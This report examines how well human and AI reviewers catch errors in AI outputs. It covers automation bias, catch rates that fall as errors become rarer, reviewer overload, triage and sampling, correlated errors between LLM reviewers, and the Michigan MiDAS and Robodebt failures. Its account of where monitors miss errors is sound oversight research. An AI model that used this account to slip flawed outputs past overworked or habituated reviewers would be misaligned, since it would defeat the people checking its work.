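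In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations than on more accurate ones. An organisation's catch rate could therefore be lower if it weights errors by the harm they cause than if it counts them equally.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. This is partly because people miss the AI's errors and partly because they reject its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed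 written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Drawing on the earlier evidence, he argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty tools. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

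The European experiment supports Green's argument, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. These results may not carry over to real work, since a doctor assessing an invented patient may check less carefully because less is at stake, or more carefully because no other patients are waiting.

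### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The mammogram study is a clear example because the radiologists could see the whole image themselves. They rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain why they did much worse when it was wrong.

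Attention also declines with time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports that performance on very demanding watching tasks can fall within five to ten minutes. At busy airport checkpoints, X-ray screeners began to detect a smaller share of prohibited items after ten minutes, and the decline grew faster as the shift went on. Breaks help, and the European Union allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

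Even a fresh reviewer is worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and give that answer sooner. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a similar result from simulated video surveillance, where participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

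Errors of omission are hard to find for a different reason. To notice that a clinical note leaves out an allergy, the reviewer has to know that the allergy should be there. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, identifies omissions as particularly difficult to find for this reason. Reviewers may also lack the time or the records to check what is on the page. People defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

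Lack of time makes this worse, but giving reviewers more time may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case, longer than many real appointments, and bad advice still misled them.

Finally, a reviewer who spots an error may not feel free to act on it. Avola is a decision-support tool for caseworkers, and its entry in a public register of algorithms says that the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which caseworkers feel compelled to accept the tool's recommendations because they believe, or their managers tell them, that it simply implements the law. Caseworkers have an incentive to accept them, because if they override the tool and turn out to be wrong, the mistake is theirs, whereas agreeing with it looks like following procedure. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026),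 in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that reviewers need the authority to override a system without harming their careers.

### Does a more accurate model make reviewers worse?

Probably, because a more accurate model gives reviewers fewer errors to find. The volunteers in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues were searching pictures, so their results may not carry over to loan files or medical notes. But suppose that reviewers of 10,000 outputs missed errors at the same rates:

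| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

Lowering the model's error rate from 10% to 1% cuts its errors tenfold but cuts the errors that get past reviewers only about fivefold. This is still a large improvement, so keeping a worse model to keep reviewers alert would be a mistake.

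A better model can do net harm, but only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Suppose the error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. In 10,000 outputs, the number of missed errors rises from 20 to 30. If reviewers catch only a third of errors to begin with, halving the error rate can't increase the number they miss, because their miss rate is already two-thirds and can't double. The danger is therefore greatest for organisations that have good reviewers and rely on them in their safety calculations.

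Rarity is only one reason to expect a decline. A better model has usually stopped making the easy mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to spot. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they have heard that the model is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers instead of people. The reviewers checked briefs by a drafter that made errors 30% of the time. When the researchers told them the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup to verify the facts, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the researchers said the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. People might behave differently, but they seem unlikely to check more carefully after hearing that a drafter rarely makes mistakes.

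Checking less is reasonable if the model is accurate enough. But a catch rate measured with last year's model is out of date once a better model replaces it, and continuing to use that rate makes the organisation's calculations unreliable.

### When reviewers do better

Reviewers do much better when they have information the model lacks. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of almost 88%. A reviewer who was in the room or can play the recording can check the text against an independent source. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, which they are likely to know first-hand.

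*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a similar result on a very small scale. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions. The same physicians left out those items 58% of the time when they wrote the notes by hand, so many of the omissions were probably details that doctors consider unimportant.

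The strongest evidence for human involvement comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, covering 4,681 cases, that gave workers an algorithm's risk predictions when they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and the researchers estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial measured what happened to children, which matters more than a catch rate, but it didn't measure how many of the algorithm's errors the workers stopped.

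Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against blind copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment, because the comparison included no known errors.

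Forming a judgement before seeing the model's answer should reduce anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of this in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that language models may bring larger benefits in collaborative arrangements like this than when doctors simply have access to one. However, the reviewer still has to do the whole task, so the AI saves them little time.

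Organisations can also send reviewers only the cases the model is unsure about, which counteracts the rarity problem. In the orthopaedic system described earlier, about 62% of the predictions deferred to clinicians were wrong, compared with 28% overall. A reviewer who finds errors in more than half of the files has good reason to keep looking. But reviewers still don't see the errors the model makes confidently.

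### Which remedies work?

Explaining the model's reasoning seems to help reviewers less than one might hope. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, but AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this improvement was not statistically significant. A persuasive explanation can also increase reviewers' trust in a wrong answer.

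A more promising approach is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of AI outputs that misled clinicians more often, and estimated that hiding these would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They derived that estimate from a statistical model and did not test it on a new group of clinicians. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) extended the idea and used a second model to select which predictions to withhold. The clinician then judges those cases unaided, which helps only if the clinician is better at them than the AI.

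Removing misleading information may also work better than warning reviewers about it. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which deleting misleading descriptions restored AI code reviewers' ability to find faults, while warning them about the descriptions did not. Hiding the model's score until an investigator has read the file applies the same principle to people.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

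An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by secretly mixing known errors into their work and counting how many they stop. Airports have done this for decades. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Orrd, 2000) described how the US Federal Aviation Administration was showing baggage screeners fake images of guns and explosives inside real luggage. This technique, called threat image projection, is now common, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues have studied how well it measures screeners' performance. The technique also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and lets them see threat images more often.

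The same method works for AI outputs, with some precautions. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software has to remove it before it takes effect, or a patient could get the wrong dose. Reviewers also need to see correct outputs that they might wrongly overturn, because planted errors alone don't measure false alarms.

Planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first set was so easy that the models caught nearly everything, and harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated a key measure. A tester can get almost any catch rate they want, for example by planting only typing mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* describes a plan to compare planted errors with natural ones, but its drafter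 made no natural errors in 140 briefs. Testers could instead reuse mistakes that the model made and customers later reported, although this leaves out the ones nobody noticed.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a company plants enough errors to raise this to 5%, it learns how reviewers perform at 5%. The measured catch rate is a fair estimate if the company keeps planting errors at the same rate, but it is likely to be too high once the planting stops.

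A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Pooling the results of ten reviewers narrows the range considerably, but it also hides differences between them, such as one reviewer approving everything.

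## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up?

A catch rate measured when reviewers have plenty of time will fall if the work grows faster than the team. If a model produces 10,000 outputs a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day. If each person can review carefully for five hours a day, the organisation needs 100 reviewers, with no time to spare.

Reviewers need spare time because outputs arrive unevenly, and a team that is always busy can never clear the backlog from a burst. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to this problem. For a single reviewer:

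average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × variability × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up. The variability factor is 0.5 if every review takes equally long. It is 1 if review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. With a factor of 1, the waits are:

| Load | Average wait, in review times | Average wait if a review takes three minutes |
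|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | about 5 hours |

Raising the load from 80% to 95% adds about 19% more work but makes the wait nearly five times as long. A large team sharing one queue has shorter waits than a lone reviewer at the same load, but no team can keep up with a load above 100%. If the volume rises to 11,000 outputs a day and the organisation still has 100 reviewers, the backlog grows by 1,000 outputs a day. The organisation would need 125 reviewers to handle the original volume at 80% load.

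Missed errors lengthen the queue further if the reviewers also have to repair the damage. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each output and is busy 80% of the time. If 1% of outputs come back for repair and each repair takes two hours, the average output takes 4.2 minutes of the reviewer's time instead of three. The load rises to 112%, so the queue keeps growing.

How much a long wait matters depends on how outputs lead to action. Under prior review, where a reviewer must approve each action first, a long wait only delays the action. If an action goes ahead unless someone objects within ten minutes, an average wait of 12 minutes means that many actions will go ahead before anyone has looked at them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats an action as denied if no reviewer can respond while it is still reversible, which blocks correct actions as well as harmful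 ones.

### Less time for each output

Many teams can't let the queue grow because customers or managers expect an answer by the end of the day, so reviewers spend less time on each output. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and that some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. Suppose reviewers could catch 90% of errors with unlimited time and 80% in three minutes. On the same curve, they would catch 60% in a minute and a half.

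Suppose the volume doubles to 20,000 outputs a day while the team stays at 100. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the number of errors rises from 100 to 200 a day, and the share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 40%. As a result, 80 errors a day get through instead of 20, even though a person still approves every output and the rules are the same.

Reviewers who speed up when the queue grows may be acting sensibly. Every minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so the longer the queue, the riskier an output must be to be worth checking. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that reviewers under congestion will sensibly let more outputs through unchecked. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) adds fatigue to a model of people supervising AI agents. In its simulations, safety was highest when the system sent people only some of the actions it could have sent, because each extra request made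 them more likely to approve the next one without thinking. This result comes from a model rather than tests on people, but it is consistent with the decline in attention among airport screeners.

### Code review since AI began writing the code

Software development is the best place to look for these effects, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record every review. A programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it joins the shared code. This is prior review, and the volume of code to review has grown quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025 (Semafor, 2026, *Google CEO says 75% of company's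 new code is AI-generated*). Pichai's figure does not measure how closely the engineers read the code.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year the average human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Each developer was therefore probably submitting about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

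Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found a similar backlog across many companies. Faros, which sells software for measuring developers' work, compared the periods of lowest and highest AI use among 22,000 developers. In the high-use periods, the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer, and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. Pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%, which is a relative increase, not a share of all pull requests. Incidents per pull request more than tripled. This may be because reviewers missed more errors, but the average pull request was also 51.3% larger, and Faros did not adjust for size.

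Developers say that their reviews have become shallower. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the survey respondents, 56% said it was harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% said it was easier. When asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that colleagues wanted an approval rather than a review.

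Records of individual reviewers suggest the same thing, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. An overloaded team would produce longer waits and fewer comments, but the agents may also have improved, in which case a higher approval rate would be justified. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but not the predicted shift to lower-effort comments.

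People also appear to be checking more of what agents write. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. The rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the rate for human-written code depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

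Review records are also becoming less reliable. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) points out that some developers now review code inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request. Faros's figure for unreviewed merges could therefore rise even if people checked everything. The evidence that review has become slower and more hurried is fairly strong, but none of these studies measured the share of errors that reviewers catch, so the number of extra errors that get through is unknown.

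### Did Amazon require senior engineers to sign off?

Amazon is often cited as having added reviewers after AI-related failures, but it denies this. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the *Financial Times* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the account. Amazon said that the report of new approval requirements was false, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the one incident that involved AI tools, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

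Internal documents complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Stack reported that Amazon's cloud division announced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a separate incident in December 2025. The senior sign-off rule remains unconfirmed. A company that adopted such a rule would send more reviews to fewer people, and their queue would grow unless they gave up other work.

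### Reviewing only the riskiest outputs

Triage means giving reviewers only the outputs most likely to be wrong or to do damage. Meta's system scores every code change for its risk of causing an incident. In an example setting given by Adams and colleagues, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% go through unflagged because they look safe.

Even so, reviewing every output may be worse. Suppose the organisation with 10,000 outputs a day has only ten reviewers, who can work 50 hours a day between them. If they review everything, they have 18 seconds per output and, on the curve used above, would catch about 18% of errors. If a score as good as Meta's picks out 1,000 outputs, they have three minutes for each and catch 80% of the errors among them, or 48% of all errors. Triage therefore more than doubles the catch rate with the same staff,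 provided the score is that good.

Meta goes further and lets some low-risk changes go live with no human review. A change has to pass fixed rules, the risk score and a check by a language model. The system has put more than 331,000 changes into use, and the changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. This comparison favors the system because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. A fairer test would randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

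### Sampling after the fact

An organisation can also let outputs take effect and check a random sample later. Reviewing 5% of 10,000 daily outputs takes 25 hours of work a day, or five reviewers. Like any retrospective review, this does not stop errors from taking effect, and reviewers never see about 95% of them.

Sampling works well for faults that repeat. If a bad update makes 1% of outputs wrong, the sample will contain about five of the 100 errors on the first day, and the organisation can stop the system and look for the rest. An error that happens once a day would take about 20 days, on average, to appear in the sample, and reviewers might then miss it. Sampling therefore protects poorly against rare, severe errors, especially irreversible ones. Meta allows some human-written code to go live before a colleague reviews it, which is reasonable because engineers can usually undo a software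 change.

A random sample is also a good way to check triage. If 40 of the day's 100 errors are among the 9,000 outputs that the score did not flag, a 5% sample of those outputs will include about two of the errors. After a few weeks, the organisation will have a rough estimate of how many errors the score misses.

### Batching and slowing the output

Reviewers can save time by handling similar outputs together, since they only have to learn the background once. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 21% of developers grouped related reviews. Approving a whole batch at once saves much more time, but the reviewer can then miss an unusual item. If one of 50 outputs is wrong and a reviewer reads three at random, there is a 94% chance that the three don't include it. Meta gives blanket approval only to tools that make the same fully specified change everywhere. It checks changes written by a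 language model individually, because the model may do something different each time.

Of these responses, only slowing the output lets reviewers check every item without spending less time on each. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, now lets projects cap the number of pull requests an outsider can have open. The Ghostty project, which develops a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. Treude and Baltes found that projects reported adopting restrictions like these more often than any other response. The errors that still get through are ones reviewers would have missed anyway, but there are fewer of them because there are fewer outputs.

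Limiting the flow of work to reviewers causes delay and lost work, including useful corrections that arrive late or never. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that used to ban all code changes during busy shopping periods. The bans reduced risk but hurt productivity so much that the company replaced them with a system based on the risk of each change. A less disruptive way to reduce the flow is to make authors check their own work first. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated this the most helpful of 14 changes to how their organisations handle reviews, although the study did not test whether it reduces errors.

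### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second model can read everything without getting tired. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests that had been reviewed by another AI tool or another copy of the same one. When the two tools were different products, the median wait for the first review was 1.2 minutes. Yet Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up, possibly because the busiest developers were the most likely to use it. More than half of the developers asked said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

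The main weakness of using language models to check one another is that they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.3.

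More accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design. Using a reviewer model from another company should therefore help somewhat, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini already come from different companies.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are plausible, so models that get the question wrong tend to choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's rate of agreement with the rate among other models that get the same question wrong. The adjustment helps identify models that are unusually alike, but it makes no difference to an organisation relying on the second model to catch errors, because an error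 that both models make gets through whatever the reason.

These figures come from models answering the same questions, so they don't measure how many errors a reviewing model would catch. A reviewing model sees a finished answer, which may be easier to check than to produce. The 87% also doesn't measure how often a second model is wrong when the first one is. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so disagreement between models is useful information, although a vote discards it. An organisation could send a person the outputs on which two models disagree, but errors on which the models agree would still get through.

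A second model, like a human reviewer, does better when it has evidence that the first model lacked. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that cites a source which may not exist. No number of models can tell whether the source exists just by reading the paper, but a model that searches the literature can find out. For code, the equivalent is to run the program and test it.

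## Where has human review been removed, or failed to stop an error?

Michigan and Australia removed employees from most decisions about who had to repay benefits, and inquiries later examined the results. At the health insurer Cigna, a Maryland high school and Detroit's police department, people still had to check the software's output, but the checks failed to prevent harm or barely took place. Some of these systems followed simple rules instead of using AI, but that makes little difference to the people affected.

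### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) around 2013. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and it could take a case from the first discrepancy to the collection of a penalty without an employee opening the file. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the steps. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. If they answered, some of the multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when the claimant also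 indicated that any false statement was unintentional.

MiDAS then billed claimants for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and if the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

The questionnaire worked like a veto window, but only the person under suspicion could object, and they often didn't know there was a deadline. The agency wrote to Kristen Mendyk at her old address after she had moved, and it collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits ten months before a questionnaire appeared in her online account. She did not answer it, and the agency added a penalty of $28,380 to an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

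Neither woman was clearly innocent. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails. Mendyk admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake, although she later signed a court settlement admitting fraud. Claimants owed the penalty only for fraud, and MiDAS had no programming to distinguish fraud from a mistake.

Appeals were a weak safeguard too. Claimants received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. In the main one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. Many people learned of the debt only after the appeal deadline had passed.

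### How much did Michigan's staff help?

The Guardian reported that the state's first review covered 22,427 automatic fraud findings and judged 93% of them wrong. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state then reassigned the agency's director. The 93% is still the best-known figure, but the state went on to review many more cases, including some that employees had handled. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

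| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than an 85% error rate suggests. But the agency used it to find fraud and impose fraud penalties, so 85% is the relevant figure.

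The table doesn't show what share of the computer's mistakes investigators caught, because the review covered only people who had received a penalty and left out anyone an investigator had cleared. If MiDAS was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases it sent to investigators, and they approved all 15 correct findings, they would have to approve about 12 of the 85 errors for 44% of the approved findings to be wrong. They would then have caught 86% of the errors. If MiDAS was wrong in only 44% of the cases it sent them, and they approved everything, they would have caught none of the errors, and the table would look the same.

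In Michigan, about 9,900 wrong findings of unemployment insurance fraud got past a person, partly because employees could use the same decision rules as the computer and relied on the same data. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 of the cases in which staff took part and reversed 47.5% of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to the agency's practice of averaging a claimant's quarterly wages over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits in the second half therefore appeared to have hidden earnings. An employee who carefully checked the averaged figure would have reached the same wrong answer.

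Another 15% of those reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who had reached the claimant at the start might have prevented these errors. Some of the reversals may have cleared people who did commit fraud, because the state had to rely on weekly wages from employers after the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging for this purpose. It reversed any finding based on averaging if the employer didn't supply those wages, and many didn't.

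Some findings that the agency attributed to employees may also have been automatic. MiDAS marked its own actions with the word "batch". In Mendyk's file, this mark appears beside each stage of the decision, and the stages changed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless concluded that an examiner had made the decision.

Michigan's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had proposed that MiDAS recommend decisions and examiners review them. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS but not to agree, so even with this review, it would have been easier to approve the system's mistakes than to correct them. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

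### What Michigan changed

The agency stopped MiDAS from deciding fraud cases in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that trained staff then investigated and decided every case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0522* (2016) made this a legal duty. The agency may not find fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy, and an employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. To establish fraud from unreported earnings, the agency must also have weekly wage data from the employer. The wage data may matter as much as the employee's review, because without it the employee would still be checking average earnings.

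Michigan said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million class-action settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In the federal lawsuit, the appeals court ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Sutton, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, 2023).

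Bridge Michigan reported that the state had awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The new system, MiUI, started in November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want to automate standard procedures so that employees have more time for complicated claims. How well that works will depend on whether the system can identify complicated claims, since a wrong finding of fraud can begin with an ordinary-looking discrepancy.

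### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Averaging caused similar errors in Australia, on a larger scale. People on benefits there reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. The Department of Human Services wanted to use those totals to find people who had under-reported. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the department's software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they failed to, it demanded repayment.

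Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The method is accurate for anyone who earns the same amount all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have a steady income.

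Before Robodebt, officials used averages only in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the figure was right. Compliance officers also reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies a year, concentrating on those most likely to involve an overpayment. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report, published by Self-Employed Australia, Robodebt applied the average automatically unless the department received and accepted other information. The projected savings depended on handling most cases entirely online, with little or no work by staff.

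By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. It was contacting about as many people in a week as officers had previously reviewed in a year.

The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's results were often inaccurate, but this finding does not give an error rate. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, but some of them may really have been overpaid, so this figure is not a count of errors. The method was unlawful in any case, because it did not calculate income as social security law required.

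Some employees noticed the errors. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned a supervisor that staff had orders to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Taylor had the information to stop a wrong debt but not the authority. A department with many officers in the same position would appear to have human review.

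### Why did outside review not stop Robodebt?

The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, reviewed it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. It resumed and ran for more than two years.

The Ombudsman had misleading information when it reached this conclusion. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission, an official named Serena Wilson did not mention this advice when meeting the Ombudsman's staff. The staff later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell,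 a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the original proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

A retrospective review by an outside body is only as reliable as the information that body receives, and here it came from officials with an interest in the outcome. The Ombudsman's approval may have made matters worse, since the department could cite it when people complained.

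In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports an announcement in November 2019 that the department would stop raising debts solely from averages. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

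IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says the Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. A lawyer it quotes summarises the report's message as the need for a human in the loop. Michigan's experience suggests that having a human in the loop is not enough, because employees there approved thousands of wrong findings while looking at averaged wages. The older Australian practice protected people better because officers investigated a discrepancy before treating it as a debt, and had few enough files to do so.

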